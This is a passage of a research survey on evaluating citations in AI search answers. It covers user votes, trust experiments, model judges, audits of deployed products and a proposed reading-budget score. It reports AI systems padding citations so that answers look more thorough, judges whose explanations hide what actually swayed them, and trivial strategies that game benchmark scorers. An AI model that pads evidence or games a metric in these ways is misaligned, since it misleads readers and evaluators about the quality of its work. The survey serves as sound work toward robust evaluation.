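They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates an answer's chance of winning from the strength of the two AI models and the differences between their answers. A positive coefficient means users tended to favour answers with more of that feature. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so in an otherwise even contest, a lead of one unit on the normalized scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

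To see whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues downloaded the cited pages for about 800 conversations. A Gemini model labelled each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.27.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes on a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. These voters cared much less about the number of citations and tended to reject answers whose citations did not support the text.

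| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Combined with irrelevant ones |
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Votes like those on SciArena would support a metric that penalizes irrelevant citations, but votes like those on Search Arena would count against it. In a 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues found that answers people rated as more useful tended to have lower citation precision.

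### Number and variety of citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, excluding ties and answers without citations. It added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a 2025 dataset in which PhD-level annotators chose between answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. It measured diversity as entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of citations to source *i*. Four citations to the same paper have a diversity of 0, while one citation to each of four papers gives 2. The analysis also controlled for length and how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer.

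On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. Both effects were larger on ResearchQA, at −6.5 and +11.7 points, but that dataset is small and compares only two models.

These results don't show that people dislike every kind of over-citation. When diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer already cites. A system that pads with new sources increases both the number of citations and their diversity. If both rise by one standard deviation, the two effects add up to about −1.7 points on SciArena but +5.2 on ResearchQA.

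The cite-everything system in the running example pads its citations in this way. Its 50 citations are spread evenly over ten passages, so its diversity is log₂ 10, or 3.3, if each passage counts as a source. The careful system's five citations can reach at most log₂ 5, or 2.3. People who like variety might therefore give the cite-everything system some credit for citing passages unrelated to its statements.

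### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Differences in the controls probably explain part of the disagreement. In SciArena votes, Zhao and colleagues found a small positive effect of citation count, and Hou and colleagues found a negative one. Because both analyses used votes from the same platform, the kind of voter can't easily explain the reversal, although the votes were not exactly the same.

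On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated the effects of length and citation count separately. Longer answers make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of every kind. Some of the apparent preference for citations, even irrelevant ones, may therefore be a preference for longer answers. The data are public, so researchers could test this with the controls that Hou and colleagues used.

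The answers with more citations may also have contained better information. Each model on Search Arena did its own search, and one Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests with a large search context and 57.6% with a medium one. Researchers could partly control for this, because the Search Arena data include the web addresses each model retrieved. On SciArena, both models received the same 30 extracts from papers, so a longer list of citations did not mean a model had found more.

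Researchers may also be better at judging citations, especially citations to papers they know. The existing data can't separate this explanation from others, because the two platforms also differ in their questions, search methods and formatting. Testing it would require general users and researchers to vote on the same pairs of answers.

Access to the sources is a less likely explanation, since voters on both platforms could open them. How often they did so may matter, but testing this would require a record of the links each voter opened before voting.

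The labels may differ too. Miroyan and colleagues inspected the citations labelled irrelevant and found some to loosely related sources and some for claims that went slightly beyond the source. Users could easily miss such errors, whereas a citation to a completely unrelated page might put them off. The two platforms also used different models to label citations, so relabelling both sets with one model and the same categories would make the comparison fairer.

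Hou and colleagues report that only SciArena and ResearchQA met their requirements: answers with citations, at least two answers per question and a clear human preference. Search Arena seems to meet them too, although most of its questions are not scientific. Hou and colleagues' findings may therefore apply only to scientific questions, and adding Search Arena to their analysis would help show whether the findings hold more widely.

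All three analyses are correlational. Answers with different citations usually differ in other ways, and no set of controls can remove every such difference.

### Experiments on trust

Experiments can avoid this problem by changing the citations while keeping the text the same. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this with 4,927 people in the United States. Each person read answers from Google's AI Overviews to the same nine questions, on topics such as vaccines and gun control. Some people saw the answers with references and others without. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness, and the average was its trust score.

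References raised trust by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant effect. People who saw references also spent about six seconds longer on each answer. Replacing a valid reference with an invalid one lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that even invalid or made-up references increase trust.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The invalid versions had only one bad reference each, so most of their references could still be valid. In five of the seven questions compared, the bad reference was a broken link. In the other two, it was a working link to an irrelevant page, which is the closest case to over-citation. The estimated effect for those two was −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.12. The experiment could have missed a penalty for an irrelevant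 reference large enough to cancel the whole benefit of having references.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either the top Google results for the answer or links taken at random from other participants' questions.

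People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they did not trust answers with five citations significantly more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues write that even random citations increased trust, but they directly compared random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked. The checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

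People rarely checked the citations. They hovered over one, which displayed its web address, for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). A reader who sees only the bracketed numbers can't tell five relevant citations from five irrelevant ones. The experiment tested citations for whole answers of up to three sentences, so it doesn't show how people would react to ten citations on every sentence.

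### Model judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four open models. Skywork-Critic is trained to judge answers, and the other three are general models. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, in percentage points.

| Judge | More citations | More diverse citations |
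|---|---|---|
| Researchers | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1 | +7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Not significant | +5.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | Not significant | +6.2 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | −12.8 | +7.0 |

Skywork penalized extra citations much more than the researchers did, but this result may not carry over to other data. On ResearchQA, none of the four models penalized extra citations as strongly as people did. All four also gave diversity more weight than the researchers did on SciArena. Padding with new sources would therefore probably help an answer judged by Llama, Gemma or Qwen, and hurt one judged by Skywork.

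None of the judges could read the cited sources. The prompt asked them to consider "appropriate use of citations", but they had only the two answers to go on. Hou and colleagues tested what the judges responded to by altering the reference lists in ResearchQA:

- Replacing the years with wrong ones or scrambling the words in the titles made every judge less likely to prefer the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points.
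- Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, had an effect of only 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was significant for two of the four judges.

So the judges reacted more to visible flaws in a reference than to a link that led to the wrong place. They are unlikely to notice a well-formatted citation to an irrelevant source.

Earlier tests of whether references sway model judges had mixed results. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) treated this effect as a form of authority bias and tested for it by adding book citations, website references and quotations from famous people to answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tried to exploit the same bias by adding genuine references from reputable sources. In one version, it matched five to seven references to each answer and spread them through the text. Neither version made GPT-4o mini favour the answers.

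Citations can also affect models when they answer questions rather than judge answers. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real or fabricated citations added. Both kinds of citation raised hallucination rates. The largest increase, 3 to 22 percentage points, came when fabricated citations accompanied true claims.

Asking a judge to explain its choice may not reveal a bias towards citations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers as recent, or as written by a human expert, and found that this changed the judges' verdicts, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels. A more reliable test is to add irrelevant citations to an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

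Model judges also disagree with experts fairly often. Zhao and colleagues tested 2025 models on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time in a separate sample. Newer models may do better, but a judge that can't see the sources still can't directly check whether they support the answer.

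### Designing a reader study

A reader study for a new metric should keep the text of each answer fixed and change only its citations. With the running example, the study could compare four versions of the same answer:

| Version | Passages cited per statement | Supporting passages among them | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0.33 |

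Comparing B with C shows the effect of relevance, because both have the same number of citations and the same amount of cited text. Comparing A with B shows whether a second good source helps, and comparing B with D shows the effect of padding.

The study should also hold these features constant:

- **Sources.** Miroyan and colleagues found that users tended to favour answers citing technology sites and reject those citing Wikipedia. Each version should therefore use similar kinds of sources.
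- **Presentation.** Citations should have the same format and position in the sentence. Each passage should be equally long and equally easy to open, since the length of the cited text affects checking time.
- **Errors.** Every version should contain the same false statements, with citations that fail to support them. Otherwise, a reader could score perfectly by accepting everything. The number of citations must not give away which statements are false.
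- **Order.** People in the experiment by Li and Aral spent the most time on the first answer, and the extra time that references prompted shrank as they went on. Each version should therefore appear equally often at every stage.

One group of participants should have to check the citations, and another should be free to ignore them. The first group would show how useful the citations are for checking, and the second would show how they affect trust in ordinary use. If the second group behaves like the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment, most of its ratings will reflect the citations' appearance rather than their content.

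The study should mainly measure how often readers correctly accept or reject a statement and how long they take. A good metric should give higher scores to versions that help readers make more correct decisions, or the same number in less time. The study can also record which version readers prefer, but a preference for the padded version, D, would not be a reason to reward padding if D made them slower or less accurate.

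Small studies could easily miss preferences of the size found on SciArena. If people choose one version 53.5% of the time, a study needs about 1,600 independent votes for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. A study that collects several votes from each person would need more, because those votes are not fully independent.

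## Auditing deployed systems for over-citing and under-citing

An audit applies citation metrics to products that people already use. The auditor can't control which pages the product retrieves and often can't see all of them, so the results depend heavily on how the auditor collects and matches the evidence.

### How an audit works

1. Choose the queries. Liu and colleagues used 1,450, including Google searches, Oxford entrance exam questions and Reddit questions submitted as soon as they appeared, before a search engine could index any replies. The mix matters. Average citation recall was 63.4% for Google queries with short answers but 44.3% for the exam questions.
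2. Capture the answers. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, used automated browser scripts, because the products' programming interfaces did not return every element they needed.
3. Split each answer into statements and match them to citations. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end. Liu and colleagues would treat the first three sentences as uncited. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, would apply the citation to all four.
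4. Fetch the cited pages. About 15% of the links in DeepTRACE led to paywalls or missing pages, and Venkit and colleagues left these out of the support scores.
5. Judge support. Liu and colleagues employed 34 people, who took about four minutes per answer. Venkit and colleagues had a language model compare every statement with every listed source. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on a sample of 100.
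6. Count the citations per statement, the statements without citations, and the listed sources that the answer never cites.

An error at any step of an audit can look like a fault in the product. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its own earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to nothing, because the audit software had caused the result. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the failures by hand.

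### Four search products in 2023

Liu and colleagues collected answers from four products in February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The last column below gives BLEU scores, which use shared word sequences to measure how closely the wording of supported sentences matched the evidence.

| Product | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Similarity to source |
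|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

YouChat often gave no citations at all. Without it, average recall would have been 65%.

Precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, since a copied sentence almost always has support but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied text about biological evolution and cited it accurately, but the answer was not much use.

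The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation compares four product averages, so it does not show that people preferred individual answers with worse citations. With four points, two unrelated, normally distributed measures would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. They would produce one at least as strong as the 0.80 correlation between copying and precision 20% of the time.

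The link between copying and precision also depends on including Bing Chat. Among the other three products, the correlation is −0.41, because Perplexity copied the least and had the highest precision. Liu and colleagues also measured similarity only where a citation gave at least partial support, so we can't tell from the scores whether copied sentences were more likely to be supported. A better test would compare individual answers from the same product and measure copying from every cited page.

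### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents. They scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
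| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 98% for working links, 89% for relevance and 55% for factual support. Factual support was 19 to 49 percentage points lower than relevance and 22 to 60 points lower than working links. A reader who only glances at the cited page would therefore miss most of the failures. A system that pads its citations by including all its search results can also score high on relevance, because those pages will mostly be on the right topic.

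Some of the failures may come from the method. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the factual judge had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down. Each citation also had to support the statement alone, which penalizes statements that combine sources. Applying a citation to earlier sentences could add failures for sentences it was not meant to cover. The sample may also be small. The paper describes 130 queries, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are possible with 30 queries per model and not with 130.

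Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92% for both. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have more material to combine. Padding could produce the same pattern, and these scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

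### Source necessity

Source necessity is the share of listed sources that an answer needs. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) introduced the measure, and DeepTRACE reused it. The auditor finds the smallest set of listed sources that covers every supported statement, then divides the size of that set by the number of listed sources.

Suppose an answer lists five sources, A to E, and makes five statements:

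| Statement | Sources that support it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, B |
| 3 | C |
| 4 | C, D |
| 5 | None |

The auditor ignores statement 5, because no source supports it. No single source supports all of the other four statements, but A and C together do, so source necessity is 2/5, or 40%. B and D duplicate support that A and C provide, and E supports none of the statements.

Both papers name an algorithm for a different problem, minimum vertex cover. It selects the fewest items (sources or statements) so that every link between a source and a statement it supports includes a selected item. Here that takes four items, which could be sources A, B, C and D, giving a necessity of 80%, or statements 1 to 4, giving 0%. An auditor should use a set cover solver instead and treat the published figures as approximate.

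*Search Engines in an AI Era* tested Bing Chat, Perplexity and You.com on 303 questions in 2024. At least 30% of each product's listed sources were unnecessary, including about half of Bing Chat's. Bing Chat also listed the most sources, but never cited 36% of them. Participants in the paper's user study described such lists as "buffing", meaning they made an answer look more thorough than it was.

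Venkit and colleagues put the same questions to newer products in August 2025. The table shows their results for five research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

| System | Sources listed | Never cited | Necessary | Citations that support their statement | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0% | 87.5% | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
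| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 51.7% | 32.8% | 31.4% | 58.9% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 5.5% | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 31.2% | 62.1% | 90.2% |

GPT-5 deep research made about 200 citations per answer, but most of its sources were necessary, so a large number of citations doesn't prove padding. A low share of necessary sources doesn't prove it either, because the sources may instead fail to support the answer's statements. Perplexity's listed sources supported so few of its statements that almost none of the sources could be necessary.

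The reported share of YouChat's sources that are necessary, 63.2%, looks too high. YouChat averaged 52.7 statements per answer, and its sources supported about a quarter of the relevant ones. Even if they supported the same share of all its statements, that would be only about 13. The smallest set of sources needed to cover 13 statements can't contain more than 13 sources, so at most 13 of its 57 sources, or 23%, should be necessary. Averaging across very different answers could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

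YouChat had only 0.8 citations per statement, although Venkit and colleagues describe it as over-citing. Its main problem was that it listed many sources it never cited. Source necessity cannot detect when sentences have too many citations, because the score is the same whether a system cites each source once or attaches every source to every sentence. An answer that cites one long document throughout also scores 100% if that document supports at least one statement.

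### Benchmarks that count citations

Some benchmarks for research agents treat the number of citations as a sign of thorough research. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets 100 research tasks and reports two citation scores. The first, citation accuracy, is the same as citation precision. The second, effective citations, is the average number of supporting citations per report, after merging statements that cite the same page for the same fact.

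The second score favors systems that cite more. It doesn't fall when a system adds irrelevant citations, and it rises when the system cites a second page that supports the same fact, because the merging applies only within one page. In the running example, the cite-everything system has ten effective citations and the careful system has four, even though their citation accuracy is 20% and 80%, respectively.

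Gemini's research agent had 111.2 effective citations per report at 81.4% accuracy, and Perplexity's had 31.3 at 90.2%. That works out to roughly 137 citations per report for Gemini, of which 25 failed, and 35 for Perplexity, of which three failed. Gemini's reports also scored highest for comprehensiveness, so many of its extra citations may have backed additional information, though the count alone can't confirm this.

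*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes another research agent, similarly criticizes the count because duplicate or low-quality sources can inflate it and a report with eight citations can never score above eight. It adds that a second version of the benchmark has replaced both citation scores with a measure of how many relevant facts the report contains.

*ReportBench* (2025) shows why evaluators should report the number of citations alongside precision. It asks agents to write academic surveys and compares their references with a list from a published survey. OpenAI's agent cited 9.9 references on average, with 38.5% on the list, while Gemini's cited 32.4, with 14.5% on the list. Gemini's agent therefore cited over 22 more references but matched only about one more, roughly 4.7 compared with 3.8. Some references outside the list may still be useful, since a published survey does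 not cite every relevant paper.

### Pages that systems read but do not cite

Systems can also fail to cite sources they used. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared search logs with citations in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 on the voting site Search Arena.

| Models | Median pages in the log | Median pages cited | Answers without citations |
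|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |
| Google Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Strauss and colleagues write that Sonar visits about ten relevant pages and cites three to four, although the median in their table is five. They estimate that Sonar and Gemini each leave about three relevant pages uncited for a typical question about current affairs.

GPT-4o seems to cite every page it reads, but its logs probably omit pages that it read but did not cite. About 7% of its citations led to pages missing from the logs, which suggests that the logs are incomplete.

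The number of uncited pages is a weak measure of under-citing. Strauss and colleagues assume that every page in the log is relevant and do not check whether the citations support the answer, so a system can get a perfect score by citing its whole log. In the running example, the cite-everything system leaves no passages uncited, while the careful system leaves at least five. This weakness matters less for their question of whether publishers get credit when AI systems use their work, because a page may deserve credit even if the reader does not need it to check the answer.

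More recent figures suggest that answers without citations have become less common. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sent 712 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and a relatively small share of the 2,848 answers had no citations. Gemini cited 5,168 different sources, or at least seven per query on average, and ChatGPT cited 10,453, or nearly 15. The two studies may have used different versions or interfaces, and these counts do not show whether the sources supported the answers.

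DeepTRACE's citation thoroughness measure also favours citing everything. It is the share of all possible correct citations to the listed sources that an answer makes. If both systems in the running example list all ten passages, ten correct citations are possible. The careful system makes four of them and scores 40%, while the cite-everything system makes all ten and scores 100%.

A more useful measure is the share of statements that have support somewhere in the available sources but no supporting citation. This share is one in five for the careful system and zero for the cite-everything system. It captures missing support without penalizing a system for citing only one of two equivalent sources.

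### Separating padding from error

None of these audits separates padding from ordinary error. A failed citation may be padding on a statement that was already well supported, or it may be the only citation on a statement that needed a different source. Both lower precision equally, but they require different fixes.

An auditor could tell them apart by checking what other support each statement has. The table applies this check to the failed citations in the running example.

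| Other support for the statement | Type of failure | Careful system | Cite-everything system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its other citations support it | Surplus citation | 0 | 40 |
| Only an uncited source supports it | Wrong source | 1 | 0 |
| No available source supports it | Unsupported statement | 0 | 0 |

If a statement needs several sources together, the auditor should exclude citations that supply part of the support before counting failures. Duplicates need a separate count because they support the statement and so never appear as failures. The cite-everything system has five duplicates, one for each statement.

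Venkit and colleagues already collect the data this breakdown requires, since they record which listed sources each statement cites and which support it. The public annotations from Liu and colleagues include verdicts on each citation and on all of a statement's citations together, which would be enough to estimate the number of surplus citations.

The breakdown still would not show why a system made a surplus citation. The model may have misjudged the page, or its developer may have told it to cite more. An outside auditor can look for signs of a rule that ignores content, such as the same block of citations after every sentence. To confirm the cause, the developer would have to change the instructions or the reward and check whether the surplus citations disappear.

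## Assembling a score and testing it against trivial strategies

Each metric discussed so far misses some form of bad citation, but an evaluator can cover most of these gaps by combining the metrics in five steps:

1. **Fix the unit.** Divide all cited text into the same units, such as 100-word passages, however the system formats its citations.
2. **Judge support.** Decide which passages, or groups of passages, support each statement, and check a sample of the verdicts by hand.
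3. **Report recall and precision separately.** A combined score can hide which of the two is low.
4. **Add a size figure.** Cited words per statement is the simplest. Evidence density is more informative if someone can mark the evidence.
5. **Run trivial strategies.** Reject any score that ranks one of them level with or above a careful system.

### Two details that change rankings

In step 2, the evaluator has to accept equivalent evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied MMDocRAG, a benchmark that gives a model 15 candidate quotes from long documents and compares the ones it cites with an answer key. In 28% of the questions it examined, a quote outside the key supplied a required fact by itself. In 46%, the key contained quotes that repeated each other, and a system had to cite all of them for full recall. The benchmark's F1 therefore favoured systems that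 cited every copy of a fact over systems that cited one.

Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems, giving full recall for any adequate copy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and GPT-4.1 mini from 10th to 21st. Both cited about five quotes per question. A small Qwen model fine-tuned by the benchmark's developers rose from 20th to 4th. The fine-tuned Qwen models cited two quotes or fewer on average. A language model labelled the copies, and human reviewers checked only 60 questions across this benchmark and another, so the exact ranks are less certain than the direction of the changes.

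*ResearchQA* dropped citation recall for a similar reason. A low score could mean that a model missed a required step in the evidence, or that it cited only one of three equally good passages for that step.

In step 3, the evaluator should calculate precision from all the citations in an answer together. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for questions about images, instead calculates it for each sentence and takes the average. Suppose a system cites one correct passage for each of four statements in the running example and all ten passages for the fifth. Its recall is 100%. Averaging by sentence gives a precision of (4 × 100% + 20%)/5, or 84%, and an F1 of 0.91, which beats the careful system's 0.80. Counting all the citations together gives 6 correct out of 14, so precision is 43% and F1 is 0.60.

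### The acceptance test

The test in step 5 needs a careful system whose quality the evaluator already knows. If none is available, people can write citations for a set of answers and then replace a fixed share, such as 20%, with wrong ones. The trivial strategies should include at least these:

- cite every passage separately
- cite all the text as one document
- cite nothing
- make one safe citation in the whole answer
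- cite a few passages at random
- copy the top search result as the answer and cite it

All but the last keep the answer's wording, so a short program can generate them from existing answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similarly easy check of τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. The check fed saved runs through the benchmark's scorer without calling a model. A successful run scored 1, and the same run with one wrong database entry scored 0, as it should. But an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

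The problem was much larger on τ-bench's airline tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some requests were impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the scorer checked only that the database had not changed. An agent that printed the whole database would pass another 2% of the tasks, because the scorer checked only that the output contained the right text. The same flaw lets a system pass by citing everything. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to report the results of trivial agents and to make sure that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer.

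John Swets, who studied search systems, stated this principle in 1967. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* quotes his four properties of a good measure. One is that "the relative willingness of the system to emit items" should not affect the result.

The two shortcuts that Gao and colleagues tried on ALCE are tests of this kind. Both copy text from the top search result and cite it. The table shows their scores on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

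| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Top search result | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Its first two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Copied text supports itself, so both shortcuts easily beat ChatGPT on citations. Only one other measure clearly penalized each shortcut. The full passage had low fluency because it was much longer than a typical human answer, but its correctness was only about five points below ChatGPT's. The two sentences were as fluent as ChatGPT's answers but left out most of the required facts. Gao and colleagues did not test a passage trimmed to an intermediate length, which might do fairly well on both measures.

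They also used the copied passage to reject ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with a reference answer, as a measure of correctness. On ELI5, the passage scored 19.1, close to ChatGPT's 20.6 and above LLaMA-13B's 16.2. They instead chose a measure based on whether the answer contains the reference answer's main claims. On that measure, the copied passage scored 3.0 and ChatGPT 12.0.

A citation score can't be expected to detect copying, because the citations are correct. The acceptance test should therefore require the citation score to penalize strategies that change only the citations, and a separate correctness score to penalize those that change the answer.

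The evaluator should run the test on questions where support is rare and on questions where it is common, because citing everything scores much better when support is common. Whenever the formula changes, the evaluator should also test new strategies designed to exploit that change. For example, in image highlighting, HalfCAM beat the score that researchers had designed to stop Fake-CAM.

### The running example in full

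The table below applies the main scores to the running example, in which each supporting passage contains 20 words of evidence. The second row shows a system that finds both supporting passages for every statement. This is not a trivial strategy, and a good score should not rank it below the careful system.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cited words per statement | Evidence density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
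| Careful | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 100 | 16% |
| Both supporting passages | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 200 | 20% |
| Cite everything, as ten passages | 100% | 20% | 0.33 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Cite everything, as one document | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1,000 | 4% |
| One correct citation in the whole answer | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 20 | 20% |

Every column fails the test if used alone. Recall ranks both cite-everything systems above the careful one. Precision and F1 rank the single document above the careful system. The single correct citation also beats the careful system on precision, density and, if fewer is better, cited words.

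F1 passes if the evaluator first divides the document into passages, because citing everything then scores 0.33 in either format. But F1 can still fail when most of the retrieved passages are relevant.

### A reading-budget score

The reading-budget score is a suggestion made here, not an established metric, and nobody has tested it with readers. It is the share of statements that a reader can verify within a fixed amount of cited text, such as 200 words per statement. To calculate it, an evaluator does the following:

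1. Put the text cited for each statement in the order in which a reader would meet it. If the order is arbitrary, average over random orders.
2. Keep the first 200 words and ignore the rest.
3. Give the statement 1 if those words fully support it and 0 if they do not. A statement without citations gets 0.
4. Average over all the statements.

The score is (1/*n*) Σ φ(*Tᵢ*, *sᵢ*), where *n* is the number of statements, *Tᵢ* is the first 200 words cited for statement *sᵢ*, and φ(*Tᵢ*, *sᵢ*) is 1 if *Tᵢ* supports *sᵢ*.

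In the running example, 200 words cover two passages. If a system cites all ten in random order, 28 of the 45 possible pairs for the first two places contain no supporting passage, so the reader verifies 1 − 28/45, or 38%, of the statements. The result is the same for the single document if its supporting passages are randomly placed and the reader starts at the top.

| System | Verifiable within 200 cited words |
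|---|---|
| Both supporting passages | 100% |
| Careful | 80% |
| Cite everything, as ten passages | 38% |
| Cite everything, as one document | 38% |
| One correct citation in the whole answer | 20% |

This order matches how much each system helps a reader. Text beyond the budget cannot raise the score, so a system that picks passages at random gets 38% whether it cites two or all ten. Irrelevant text placed before the evidence can lower the score by pushing the evidence past the budget, but adding a second good source does not.

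The budget of 200 words is about a minute's work. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021), people who did not yet know the question they would have to answer read passages at about 225 words per minute, or 200 words in 53 seconds. People who knew the question in advance read faster, and their task was closer to checking a citation, but deciding whether the text supports the statement takes extra time.

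The score also penalizes a system for making readers search inside a source. *Relevance and Effort* found that ratings of search results often don't match how real users behave, partly because trained raters will search a difficult document for the relevant part but users may not. A citation that opens a long document at the right paragraph should get credit, and the evaluator can start counting words there.

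### Precedents in information retrieval

With 100-word passages, the reading-budget score is a form of **recall at *k***, which measures how much of what a searcher needs appears in the first *k* results. Here *k* is 2, and the results are the citations for one statement. Recall at *k* never falls as *k* grows, so it is only meaningful when *k* is fixed. On ASQA, Gao and colleagues found 35.1% of the correct short answers in the top search result, 56.8% in the top five and 78.4% in the top 100.

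Yuan and colleagues define a version of the measure that counts a question as a success only if the first *k* pages include at least one page establishing each required fact. On 46 questions whose facts appeared on several pages, this raised a keyword search method's score from 19.6% to 43.5% at *k* = 1, because the original measure counted only the pages in the answer key. The same rule suits statements that need several sources.

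**Expected search length** measures effort instead of success. Cooper (1968) defined it in *Expected search length* as the average number of irrelevant documents a user must go through to find as many relevant ones as they want. If the documents are in random order, it is *i* × *s*/(*r* + 1), where *i* is the number of irrelevant documents, *r* the number of relevant ones and *s* the number wanted. For a system that cites all ten passages, this is 8 × 1/3, or about 2.7 irrelevant passages. Adding the supporting passage gives the 11/3, or about 3.7 passages (367 words), calculated at the start. If a statement needed both relevant passages, the reader would go through 16/3 + 2, or about 7.3 passages.

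Cooper also compares this length with that of a random search, so citing everything in random order scores 0. But the length is undefined when the cited text contains no support, as with the careful system's fifth statement, because the reader never finds any. The reading-budget score counts such a statement as a failure.

The closest precedent for counting words is *Expected reading effort in focused retrieval evaluation* (Arvola, Kekäläinen and Junkkari, 2010), which measures effort as the amount of text a user is expected to browse to find the relevant part of a document.

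### Ways to game the reading-budget score

A developer judged on this score could raise it without improving the citations. The table shows four ways to do this in the running example. The first, third and fourth start from the careful system, which scores 80%.

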